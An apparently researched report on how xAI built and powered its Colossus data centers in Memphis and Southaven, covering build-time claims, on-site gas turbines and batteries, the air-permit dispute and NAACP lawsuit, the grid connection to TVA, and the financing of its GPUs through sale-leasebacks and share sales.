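The August date is hard to believe for the whole cluster, because the turbines were not fully connected until at least two weeks later. That leaves a start between early June and 20 July. xAI had racks in the building by 22 July, so the count may well have begun when the first racks arrived, or when crews began preparing the halls for them. SpaceX seems to leave construction out of such counts, since it gives 64 days for the next cluster and cites that figure as evidence of how quickly it can expand its facilities "once built".

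If the count did begin with the first racks, "even faster" is wrong, because only 52 to 82 days passed at Colossus 1 between the first rack and Musk's announcement of the full cluster.

The 122-day count for Colossus 1 began much earlier in the work, at what xAI called the groundbreaking, about nine days after the new road appeared. If the count for Colossus 2 also began about nine days after the first land clearing, it would start on 9 March 2025, and the build would have taken 183 to 224 days. SpaceX could treat felling pines next to a warehouse as preparation, but it would then have to say which later step was the groundbreaking and why the build excludes three months or more of ownership.

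Epoch's dates allow a fairer comparison, since at both sites they begin with the first visible work on the ground. Epoch AI has Colossus 1 reaching 139 MW of IT power after 131 days. Colossus 2 reached 239 MW after 192 to 233 days, depending on when in the gap between images the cluster was ready. Dividing power by time gives:

Colossus 1: 139 MW ÷ 131 days ≈ 1.1 MW a day

Colossus 2: 239 MW ÷ 192 to 233 days ≈ 1.0 to 1.2 MW a day

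By this measure, xAI built at almost the same rate both times, and the second site took longer because it was bigger. Computing capacity grew faster at the second site, by 1,200 to 1,450 H100-equivalents a day compared with about 760 at the first, mostly because of Nvidia's newer chips.

The result is still impressive, because larger projects often take longer per megawatt and xAI was working with a new generation of hardware while it finished another site across town. But it doesn't support SpaceX's implication that xAI had cut its build time by a quarter.

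### What xAI did differently

Data Center Frontier points out that xAI used the same basic method at both sites, installing standard racks in an industrial shell. The sites differ in their racks, cooling, room for growth and power source.

Each NVL72 rack at Colossus 2 connects 72 GPUs as one system, whereas a rack at Colossus 1 holds eight separate servers. Because the new racks are denser, the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 needed about 1,530 racks, slightly fewer than the roughly 1,560 needed for the first 100,000 at Colossus 1. Based on SpaceX's power figures, each new rack draws about 137 kilowatts, compared with about 83 for the older ones. Crews therefore had to install about as many racks as in 2024, but supply each with two-thirds more power and cooling. The new cluster provided 2.8 times the computing capacity.

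xAI and its suppliers also had some practice installing this hardware before they filled the second building. By 22 July, xAI had added 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 1, enough to fill more than 400 NVL72 racks.

Both sites began with air-cooled chillers outdoors. At Colossus 1, xAI later switched to cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. At Colossus 2, it kept adding chillers, which release heat directly into the air and need very little water once the pipes are full. Colossus 1 draws on a 20-inch water main, whereas in May MLGW listed a main of only 4 to 6 inches at Colossus 2's Tulane Road site. In a later update, MLGW gave the size as 8 inches and said xAI had not requested additional water service.

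xAI thus avoided having to wait for a larger water connection or a treatment plant. The price is electricity: Epoch notes that air cooling generally has a higher overhead than evaporative cooling. For a company short of power this is a real cost, and xAI evidently preferred it to a delay.

The new site also had far more room. xAI had chosen the Colossus 1 building because it could start quickly there, but at Colossus 2 it paid for space that it would not need for months. The first 110,000 GPUs were a fifth of the 550,000 that Musk had announced for Colossus 2. In September, SemiAnalysis listed several ways to fit in the rest. The warehouse is 40 feet high, so xAI could double the space by adding a second floor, or it could pack the existing floor in an unusual layout. It could also put up another building on land it already owned, or buy more land in Mississippi.

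Even so, construction seems to have been cheap. In its published filing, SpaceX says only that construction at Colossus 2 cost considerably less per megawatt than industry benchmarks. An earlier draft put the cost at $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters, about a quarter of the benchmark, but SpaceX removed the figure before publication, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, fitting out the first 210 MW would have cost about $570 million. Epoch's standard estimate for construction, which includes land and utility works, would give almost $2.9 billion for a site with 239 MW of IT power. The ready-made shell explains some of the difference. The rest may depend on what SpaceX counted, such as whether it included the turbines and batteries.

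The biggest change was where the power came from. At Colossus 1, xAI had parked gas turbines next to the building. It considered doing so again, and Hardiman's *Chamber* reports documents showing plans for dozens of turbines at the new data center. After strong opposition in Memphis, the chamber stated in May that xAI would not put any there. xAI instead generated the power at the former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran medium-voltage lines from there to the warehouse. The plant is about a mile to the south, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025).

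## Power without waiting for the grid

xAI could pay its suppliers to hurry with racks and chillers, but money does less to speed up a grid connection. Other organizations carry out most of the steps, and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. In Memphis, a company that wants a large supply applies to MLGW, but TVA's board also has to vote on any firm supply above 100 MW. The site then needs a substation, which lowers the voltage to a level its equipment can use.

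TVA also needs enough power to sell. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a newsletter survey of the Memphis sites, reports that TVA risked missing its reserve margin targets over the next five years. The reserve margin is the generating capacity a utility keeps beyond its expected peak demand, and a customer the size of Colossus 1 reduces it even where the power lines are ready.

### Turbines at the Electrolux factory

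The factory's existing power supply could run only a small part of the first cluster, so xAI put rented gas turbines next to the building. These arrive on trailers and need little more than a gas pipe, a level pad and cables. Measured AI reports up to 18 turbines in June and July 2024, when crews were installing the first racks.

By 31 March 2025 there were 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 421 MW, or an average of 12 MW each, according to an aerial count by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm. If the first 18 were the same size on average, they could generate about 217 MW. The first 100,000 GPUs needed 139 MW of IT power, or 167 to 195 MW with cooling at Epoch's usual overheads. Those 18 turbines could therefore have run the whole cluster that Musk announced on 2 September 2024 without grid power.

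Large-scale grid power came much later. TVA's board approved 150 MW on 7 November 2024, and the supply went live through a new substation on 1 May 2025, 241 days after Musk's announcement. That was enough to run and cool roughly 77 to 90 percent of the first 100,000 GPUs, but xAI had already installed 200,000. The board approved up to 150 MW more on 11 February 2026, almost a year after the cluster reached that number.

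The two utilities were quick by national standards. xAI was drawing the first 150 MW less than a year after asking for it, while the average wait in the United States is four years. It helped that the nearby transmission line needed only $1.7 million of improvements and that xAI paid the roughly $35 million cost of building the substation. xAI gets that money back through rebates on its monthly bill. MLGW then takes ownership of the substation, so the utility keeps the equipment if xAI leaves.

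xAI also agreed to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, said after the 2024 vote that TVA had "an obligation to serve" but could set conditions. As LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reports, xAI committed to install Megapacks and to show that it could reduce its load at 30 minutes' notice. Before the vote, a source had told Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, that the company would go all the way down to zero. The terms that Measured AI describes are milder: cuts of 50 to 80 percent, lasting two to four hours, perhaps four or five times a year.

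Critics object that xAI can meet such a request by running its gas turbines harder, which reduces demand on the grid but pollutes the local air. Whether it needs to do so depends on its batteries. If a 150 MW supply were cut by 80 percent for four hours, xAI would have to replace 480 megawatt-hours (MWh). Colossus 1 has more than 240 Megapacks, which store about 940 MWh when full, so they could cover the longest cut without extra gas. After the second 150 MW arrives, the same cut would require 960 MWh, slightly more than the batteries hold, and would leave no charge for their other use.

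### How batteries steady a training run

That other job is to smooth the power demand of training. A GPU draws close to full power while it calculates and much less while it waits to exchange results with the others. The GPUs in a training cluster do this in unison, so their swings add up, whereas the machines in an ordinary data center do unrelated work and their swings mostly cancel out. Musk has described shifts of 10 to 20 MW several times a second.

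A gas turbine can't follow changes that fast. When demand jumps, the extra energy first comes from the spinning rotor, which slows down and lowers the frequency of the current. The control system then feeds in more fuel, but by the time the turbine responds, the GPUs may have paused again, in which case the rotor speeds up too much. Measured AI summarizes field data from Tesla showing that generator power, frequency and even mechanical vibration become unstable when the batteries are off.

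The batteries prevent this as follows:

1. Crews connect the Megapacks to the same medium-voltage circuit as the turbines and the computers, so that all of them share one voltage and one frequency.
2. Each Megapack has an inverter, which turns the battery's direct current into alternating current. It holds the voltage and frequency near set values instead of copying whatever the turbines produce, which engineers call grid-forming control.
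3. When the GPUs start calculating and demand rises above what the turbines supply, the batteries discharge to fill the gap.
4. When the GPUs pause, the turbines keep producing about the same power as before, and the batteries absorb the surplus.

The turbines then supply close to average demand. According to Measured AI, the batteries remove more than 70 percent of the variation, which would reduce a 20 MW swing to less than 6 MW at the turbines. That figure seems to come from Tesla, which sells the batteries.

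Smoothing takes a lot of power but very little stored energy. For a swing of 20 MW that lasts a quarter of a second:

20 MW × 0.25 seconds = 5 megajoules ≈ 1.4 kilowatt-hours

One Megapack stores about 3,900 kilowatt-hours and delivers roughly 2 MW, so ten of them could cover the swing. They could do this around the clock because charging and discharging nearly balance. Colossus 1 had 168 Megapacks by 22 May 2025, and Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 at the Memphis hub. Those 720 would store about 2.8 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply 1,000 MW for almost three hours. Smoothing alone would not need most of that capacity, so the rest must be there for outages and requests from TVA.

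### A power plant across the state line

xAI never filed a final request for a large grid connection at Colossus 2, so it had none to wait for. MLGW supplies the site with only about 0.5 MW for general use. On 16 July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the former Duke Energy gas plant in Southaven, the site that would power the warehouse. Musk posted photographs of the first racks six days later, so xAI was already filling the warehouse when it bought the plant.

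xAI had already arranged for turbines in April 2025, when it formed a joint venture called Stateline Power with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a company that rents out gas turbines. Solaris owns 50.1 percent and xAI 49.9 percent. Each contributed $86 million, xAI in cash and Solaris in purchase orders with the manufacturer Solar Turbines, which gave xAI a share in the place Solaris already held in the queue. The venture can supply up to about 900 MW, which xAI rents under a seven-year contract. Solaris also rented out about another 240 MW at Colossus 1, according to SemiAnalysis, almost exactly the capacity of the 15 turbines that xAI later kept there under a permit.

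The orders helped with the long term, but SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that Solaris expected to have its full 1.1 GW running for xAI only by the second quarter of 2027. xAI needed machines immediately, so in August 2025 it started bringing in a temporary fleet of trailer-mounted turbines, many of them built around aircraft engines. By 16 September, 62 days after the purchase of the plant, seven 35 MW turbines were running and about 460 MW was installed or under construction.

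Seven turbines make 245 MW. The first cluster, with 239 MW of IT power, would need 287 to 335 MW including cooling. The turbines running in mid-September could not have supplied it at full load, which is another reason to date the complete cluster to October. The power plant may also explain SpaceX's figure of 91 days. The purchase was on 16 July, and 91 days later was 15 October, four days before the satellite image in which the turbines looked connected. This could easily be a coincidence, because a start at any time in the previous five weeks would also fit the evidence.

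xAI's tax agreement with the local authorities in Mississippi provides for temporary lines to carry the electricity to Tennessee, and permanent underground ones later. The plant doesn't sell power to the grid. It also supplies a third xAI data center, in Southaven itself, which helps explain why the temporary fleet kept growing after the first cluster was running.

xAI said in January 2026 that it was operating 27 turbines for Colossus 2. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. An expert for the company's opponents, working from aerial images and the company's own inventory, had already counted 57 on 15 May. xAI reported 59 to a court in June and said that it expected another by the end of the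 month. That matches the regulator's June figure and suggests that its May figure was out of date.

### Twelve months without a permit

The federal Clean Air Act generally requires a large new stationary source of pollution to get a permit before construction begins, and the permit sets the controls it must use. Vehicles and portable engines fall under different rules, often called nonroad rules, because they don't stay in one place. xAI's speed at both sites depended on treating its turbines as portable machines, at least at first.

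xAI first tried turbine power in Memphis. In early 2025 it applied to install 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1. Most of the 35 turbines that SELC photographed there had no permit at the time. SELC threatened to sue and demanded that the county order xAI to stop and fine the company $25,000 a day. The Shelby County Health Department then approved the 15 turbines. xAI had begun to remove the temporary units in about May 2025, when the substation came online. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, in a letter to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted an xAI manager describing the Mississippi plan as copy and paste from Colossus 1.

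In Mississippi, xAI first got a written opinion from the state regulator, MDEQ. On 29 July 2025, 13 days after xAI bought the plant, MDEQ told the company that the turbines needed no air permit as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. In January 2026, the EPA said that temporary turbines may still need permits if their emissions exceed federal thresholds, but MDEQ did not withdraw the exemption.

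On 11 March 2026, the regulator issued a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW. The permit covers none of the 57 units that the opponents' expert listed in May. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the plant. At least 27 of the permanent turbines were under construction in July. Environmental groups are challenging this permit as well.

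The permits show how much the exemption matters for air quality. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Measured AI collects figures for each fleet's potential emissions, meaning the most it could release in a year:

| Fleet | Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides a year | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, with permit | 15 | 247 MW | 87 tons | 0.35 tons |
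| Southaven permanent plant, with permit | 41 | 1,240 MW | 423 tons | 0.34 tons |
| Southaven temporary fleet, March 2026 | 27 | at least 495 MW | 1,733 tons | up to 3.5 tons |

The last row uses an estimate by the opponents' expert, so it may be high, but a few pessimistic assumptions can't explain a tenfold difference. The main cause is that only 14 of the 57 temporary turbines counted in May had selective catalytic reduction, which the permits require. It turns most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. xAI could have generated its own power with far less pollution, but the cleaner machines this required were mostly still on order.

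The same expert's estimate for the 57 turbines is higher, at about 5,300 tons a year. The Memphis airport emits 1,077 tons, and TVA's 1.1 GW Allen gas plant emits 230. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* also cites in its headline an alleged 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

### What residents measured and what officials replied

There is little direct evidence of how the turbines' potential emissions affect the air that neighbors breathe. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, put up three air monitors at her home. In a preliminary analysis of four months of readings, fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time. The monitors don't measure how much of that came from the turbines. The American Lung Association gave its lowest grade for ozone to both Shelby County and DeSoto County,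 where Southaven lies. Shelby's grade covers 2022 to 2024. DeSoto's came out in the same year, and if it covers the same period, the air there was already poor before the Southaven turbines arrived.

The evidence on noise is more direct. An acoustics firm reported in March 2026 that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Logsdon told Scientific American that the noise keeps her children awake. She and other residents have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but the magazine's reporter found that it did little to muffle the plant.

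SpaceX did not answer Scientific American's questions. *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that the company said that summer it had reconfigured electrical equipment to reduce noise and limit the effect on residents. Local officials have mostly defended the project on legal and economic grounds. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, said the turbines were unpermitted but not illegal, since the company didn't need a permit for the first year. The mayor expected the expansion to bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in revenue for the city, county and schools. Governor Tate Reeves called it the largest private investment in the state's history and warned that a court order against the turbines could disrupt the economy.

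In these replies, no one disputes the emissions. Jerome's point matters most for xAI, because the claim that the company did nothing illegal depends on the exemption being valid.

### The lawsuit and the agreement to remove 69 turbines

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. They allege that the companies installed turbines at Southaven between August and December 2025 without the required permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). They want the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction.

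If each of the 27 turbines in the complaint counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, which may not have been enough to change xAI's decision. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $6.5 million to $7.9 million a day for a cluster with 239 MW of IT power. xAI was training its own models there at first and wasn't earning that much, but the estimate gives an idea of what a day of operation was worth.

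On 15 June, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and to have it dismissed for good. It argued that the suit threatened national, economic and energy security, and a Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support national security work at the frontier. The EPA had said that turbines like these might need permits, but the Justice Department wanted to stop a court from deciding whether they did.

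A Mississippi state commission then signed an agreement with MZX Tech on 30 July, when the 12-month limit was about to expire for the first turbines. The agreement sets dates for removing all 69 temporary units, and SpaceX said that removals would begin in August. Most of the fleet stays on roughly the schedule xAI would have had anyway, although headlines described the agreement as a removal order. Thirteen turbines can run until the end of 2026, past the limit that had justified the exemption, because construction of the permanent plant was late. The 42 turbines that xAI added in 2026 can stay into 2027, the newest until July.

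On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but ruled that the department had no power to end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the NAACP, calls such suits a last resort for communities when regulators don't hold polluters to account. If the government could dismiss these suits at will, it could have kept anyone else from testing the exemption in Southaven, and it could block similar challenges elsewhere.

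Eleven days later, the judge rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She confirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the Clean Air Act and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air rules (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's advice. The judge accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its view but said the view did not bind the court. xAI could still use that advice to argue for lower penalties.

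Neither ruling decides whether xAI broke the law, and the turbines have kept running. The company has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit, arguing that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). But the October ruling removes the legal argument xAI relied on for its fast start at Southaven. Another company using the same method in Mississippi could no longer assume that a trailer and a 12-month limit would be enough.

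### The TVA connection and the months saved

xAI did eventually turn to the grid for Colossus 2. By August 2026 it had asked TVA to supply the campus directly, as Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*, reports. On 29 November, Musk posted that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, and that this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*, notes that the whole city of Memphis peaks at around 2 GW, so one customer would take almost half as much as the city.

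The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*, published a day after Musk's post, says the two are "officially linked" and reports TVA's assurance that the connection should not affect power or rates in Memphis. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), however, TVA had not given a capacity in megawatts, a date or a specific line, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW. Local reporting therefore confirms the connection, but the gigawatt figure is still Musk's. His post also doesn't make clear how much power was flowing that day.

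Work on the connection must have started well before the announcement. Measured AI had earlier described a substation for 230 and 500 kilovolts on land next to the warehouse. It said the substation was for distributing xAI's own power, but moving electricity one mile doesn't require 500 kilovolts, so the substation makes much more sense as preparation for connecting to TVA.

The new supply would also make up for the capacity xAI loses under the July agreement, which requires it to replace 1,775 MW of temporary turbines with a permanent plant of about 1,200 MW. Almost a gigawatt from TVA would more than cover the difference of roughly 575 MW and bring the total to a little over 2 GW. TVA (2026) said in August that its board was changing the rate structure so that households and small businesses would not pay for AI's power.

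On-site generation saved xAI an estimated eight months or more at Colossus 1. The first 100,000 GPUs were online about eight months before the site got its first large grid supply, and that supply could not have run all of them.

For Colossus 2, the answer depends on what xAI would have done instead. The table counts from 19 October 2025, when the first cluster and its turbines looked complete:

| If xAI had waited for | Power arrives | Time saved |
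|---|---|---|
| A grid connection as fast as at Colossus 1, requested in March 2025 | by March 2026 | up to 5 months |
| Its permitted turbines in Southaven | after July 2026 | at least 9 months |
| The TVA connection it actually got | 29 November 2026 or later | at least 13 months |
| An average US grid connection, requested in March 2025 | March 2029 | about 41 months |

The first row is optimistic, because Colossus 2 needed about twice as much power as TVA first approved for Colossus 1, from a utility already short of spare capacity. The last row is too pessimistic for Memphis, where TVA and MLGW have moved much faster than average. The third row is also flawed, because xAI might have asked TVA earlier if it had not had turbines. A reasonable estimate is that not waiting for the grid saved about a year on Colossus 2, give or take several months. Nearly all of that saving came from the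 temporary turbines. If xAI had generated its own power but waited for the permitted plant, the first 110,000 GPUs would have sat idle until at least the summer of 2026.

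## Getting the chips and paying for them

Idle GPUs would have cost xAI far more than an idle building. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $9.1 billion by the time its first cluster was ready. Subtracting construction costs at Epoch's standard rate leaves about $6.2 billion for the 110,000 GPUs and their servers and network, or about $56,000 per GPU. If this hardware lasts five years, each month it sits idle wastes roughly $100 million of its value.

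An empty hall wastes less money than idle chips, but a lab can't train anything in it, so building the hall faster doesn't help if the chips arrive late. Nvidia's newest GPUs are scarce, so a buyer needs an allocation, which is a share of Nvidia's output with planned delivery dates. It also needs the cash to pay for the chips.

### H100s for Colossus 1

The best evidence of how Musk's companies dealt with Nvidia comes from internal Nvidia emails, which CNBC reported on 4 June 2024, the day before the Memphis chamber announced Colossus 1. AllSides' *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* (2024) reprints the opening of that report. In April, Musk had told investors that Tesla would go from 35,000 active H100s to 85,000 by the end of the year. Later that month, someone at Nvidia wrote in an email that his remarks conflicted with Tesla's bookings.

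According to a memo from the previous December, Musk had 12,000 H100s that Nvidia had set aside for Tesla sent to his social network, X. In exchange, Tesla took over X's orders for 12,000 H100s, due in January and June 2024. Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X* quotes the memo and CNBC's finding that the swap delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's processors by months.

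Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, according to *Emails Show Elon Musk Diverted a $500 Million Shipment of Nvidia Chips* (Altchek, 2024). If so, the swap put the GPUs to work sooner. But Tesla has its own shareholders, and Musk was deciding for both sides. Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited the CNBC report in a letter to Tesla's board about his conflicts of interest.

The swap explains little of how xAI filled Colossus 1. It involved 12,000 GPUs, compared with 100,000 in the first cluster, and the memo concerns a cluster at X, about six months before the first racks reached Memphis. X also gave up deliveries planned for June 2024, when xAI was about to start installing racks. If X would otherwise have passed those chips to xAI, the swap left slightly fewer for Memphis that summer. The swap does show that Musk could change the order in which Nvidia served his companies,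 whereas a lab with no sister company would have had to persuade an unrelated customer to wait.

Less is known about the rest of the H100s. xAI bought its servers from Dell and Supermicro, so some of the GPUs may have come from those companies' allocations. The racks arrived within about 12 weeks, and the suppliers needed time to assemble them, so Nvidia had probably committed most of the chips by the spring, around the time xAI leased the factory. That would also explain why quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data center alarmed Musk, since the chips would have been ready long before the building.

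xAI could afford these GPUs without unusual financing. If CNBC's $500 million covers the 12,000 GPUs in the swap, each cost about $42,000. At that price, the first 100,000 would have cost $4.2 billion and all 200,000 about $8.3 billion. By the end of 2024, xAI had sold about $13.8 billion of preferred stock to investors other than X, based on the share counts and prices in SpaceX's filing. Preferred stock is a class of shares whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails.

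### An allocation without the money

Colossus 2 was a much larger purchase. The 550,000 Blackwell GPUs that Musk announced in July 2025 would cost about $31 billion at Epoch's implied price. SpaceX reports that its AI segment, which includes X, had $3.2 billion in revenue and a $6.4 billion operating loss that year.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that xAI had its allocation from Nvidia and would have the data center ready for the GPUs, but still had to raise the money to buy them. The most likely source seemed to be the Middle East, where Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund was reportedly preparing to play a large part in a new funding round. SemiAnalysis had heard of a sum as high as $40 billion, but doubted that most investors could justify valuing xAI above Anthropic. As a fallback, Musk could have Tesla invest, or borrow against his own shares in Tesla and SpaceX.

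The shortage of money does not seem to have delayed the first cluster. IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* reported that around 100,000 GB200s were online while xAI was still arranging a $20 billion deal to finance chips. xAI must have paid for those GPUs, or obtained them on credit, before that deal was complete, so SemiAnalysis's warning applied mainly to the expansion.

The same article said xAI planned to install another 200,000 chips over the next few months, but this took longer than planned. Epoch AI sees evidence of 110,000 GB300s by 6 April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by 15 June, which brought the site to about 440,000 GPUs, or 80 percent of Musk's total. These dates depend on cooling and power as well as chips, so they don't show whether Nvidia delivered late.

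### Selling the chips and renting them back

xAI raised much of the money by renting GPUs from a fund that had bought them. The fund, Valor Compute Infrastructure, belongs to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, a friend of Musk and a director of SpaceX. Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B* cites an early Wall Street Journal report of talks on up to $12 billion of debt. The plan then grew to $20 billion, which Verdict splits into about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. It works like this:

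1. Investors put equity into the fund, and lenders add debt secured on the GPUs.
2. The fund uses the money to buy GPUs.
3. An xAI subsidiary rents the GPUs for five years. The lease is "triple net", so the subsidiary also pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes.
4. The rent repays the lenders and gives the investors their return.

The equity protects the lenders, because the GPUs could lose more than a third of their value before they were worth less than the debt. Nvidia was one of the investors and was reportedly willing to put in up to $2 billion. It was therefore helping to finance purchases of its own chips, and it had a stake in xAI's ability to pay while also controlling xAI's chip allocation.

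tED Magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* reports that funds run by the asset manager Apollo led $3.5 billion of financing for a completed $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment, including GB200s. If the $5.4 billion paid for one cluster of 110,000 GPUs, the equipment cost about $49,000 per GPU, not far below the $56,000 implied by Epoch's figures.

*Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the xAI subsidiary signed leases with Valor in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. SpaceX lists total payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million under the three leases. The leases are similar in size and were signed three months apart, which suggests that each financed a batch of about 110,000 GPUs, although SpaceX does not say which lease covers which cluster. If each batch cost $5.4 billion,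 xAI pays 22 to 29 percent more than the purchase price over the life of each lease.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that xAI had the GPUs before Valor did. They record the deals as "failed sale-leasebacks", in which a company sells an asset and rents it back without giving up control of it. Accountants treat such a deal as a loan secured by the asset. xAI could therefore take delivery of one batch, sell it to Valor, and put the proceeds toward the next.

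Leasing saved less cash in the short term than the reported five-year lease suggests. xAI had paid Valor $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026, about twice what it would have paid by then in equal monthly installments on the three leases. Some of that may have been deposits.

Roytburg reads the filing as saying that SpaceX guarantees the payments, and infers that xAI could not get this financing on its own credit. But the filing names the guarantor as SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries", which could mean xAI itself, and xAI was still a separate company when it signed the first two leases. xAI had also borrowed through secured notes at 12.5 percent interest, which supports her view that its credit was weak. Any guarantee also makes the structure less attractive to xAI, because its main advantage was that lenders could claim only the GPUs.

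Two governance experts told Roytburg they were worried about the terms. Robert Willens, who teaches at Columbia Business School, noted that SpaceX says the terms of its dealings with Tesla are no less favorable than a stranger would offer, but does not say this about Valor. SpaceX and Valor did not answer her questions. If the rent is above the market rate, xAI paid extra for its speed, and part of the extra money went to a firm run by one of SpaceX's directors.

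This way of paying for GPUs has since spread well beyond xAI. Nvidia has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and four other firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time.

### The share sale and SpaceX's money

xAI also sold shares, and the largest sale was its Series E. SpaceX's filing lists 265 million authorized shares at $75.46 each, which comes to $20 billion. Investors had bought $13.5 billion of them by the end of 2025. The remaining $6.5 billion probably followed in early 2026, since SpaceX took in $7.4 billion more from share sales in the first quarter than a year earlier. The Series E price was about twice the $36.56 of Series D, so xAI gave up half as many shares for each dollar it raised.

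Musk's other companies bought some of these shares. SpaceX owned about 55 million Series D shares before it bought xAI, according to the filing. They were worth $2 billion at the issue price. In May 2026, Tesla owned 18,990,195 SpaceX shares. Adjusted for the merger's exchange ratio and the later stock split, these correspond to 26.5 million xAI shares, which would have cost almost exactly $2 billion at the Series E price. SemiAnalysis was therefore right that Musk could turn to Tesla for money, although Tesla's $2 billion was only a tenth of the Series E round.

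The financing of Colossus 2 is easy to misread because four different sums all come to about $20 billion:

| Sum | What it was | Was it new money for chips? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Planned size of the Valor chip fund | Yes |
| $20.2 billion | Total xAI owes under the three Valor leases | No, this is mostly repayment |
| $20 billion | Series E shares | Partly, as xAI could spend it on anything |
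| $20 billion | SpaceX bridge loan, March 2026 | Mostly not |

A month after the merger, SpaceX took out the bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company uses until it arranges longer-term funding. SpaceX used it mainly to repay the debts of xAI and X, including the 12.5 percent notes. Payments on old debts that quarter were about $14.7 billion higher than a year earlier, which would leave roughly $5 billion of the loan for other purposes. The interest rate on the new loan is a benchmark rate plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating, so the merger made xAI's existing debt much cheaper.

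The merger also gave xAI a profitable parent. SpaceX's Connectivity business, mostly Starlink satellite internet, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and SpaceX held $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March 2026. It raised more money in the June share sale and also earns money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2026) estimates that these rentals could bring in about $26 billion a year. None of this money could have paid for the first cluster, which was running more than three months before the merger.

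The AI segment's capital spending then rose from about $35 million a day in 2025 ($12.7 billion in total) to $86 million a day in the first quarter of 2026 ($7.7 billion in total). AI's share of SpaceX's capital spending rose from 61 percent to 76 percent.

These totals offer a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates. The segment spent $20.5 billion over the 15 months. Epoch puts Colossus 2 at $18.6 billion as of 6 April 2026, and the 30,000 Blackwell GPUs that xAI added at Colossus 1 would have cost about $1.7 billion, for a total of $20.3 billion. The figures are probably this close partly by chance, because capital spending can include deposits on later chips and leave out equipment xAI had received but not yet paid for. SpaceX also received $1.2 billion more in product rebates that quarter than a year earlier, which may have lowered the real price of the hardware.

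### What a megawatt cost

Two published costs for Colossus 2 differ by a factor of 14. The lower one is the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX removed from its prospectus. SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which calls the site Macrohard, labels it "data center construction costs" and gives the industry benchmark as $12.3 million. The higher one follows from Epoch's estimate for the whole site in June 2026:

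$35.8 billion ÷ 946 MW ≈ $37.8 million per MW

The main difference is that Epoch includes the chips. About $12 million of its figure is for construction, close to SpaceX's benchmark, and the other $26 million is for GPUs, servers and networking. The megawatts also differ slightly. If SpaceX counts only server power as compute power, its figure falls to about $2.4 million per megawatt of IT power.

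| Cost | Per megawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's draft | $2.7 million | Construction of the first two clusters |
| Benchmark in the draft | $12.3 million | Construction of a typical data center |
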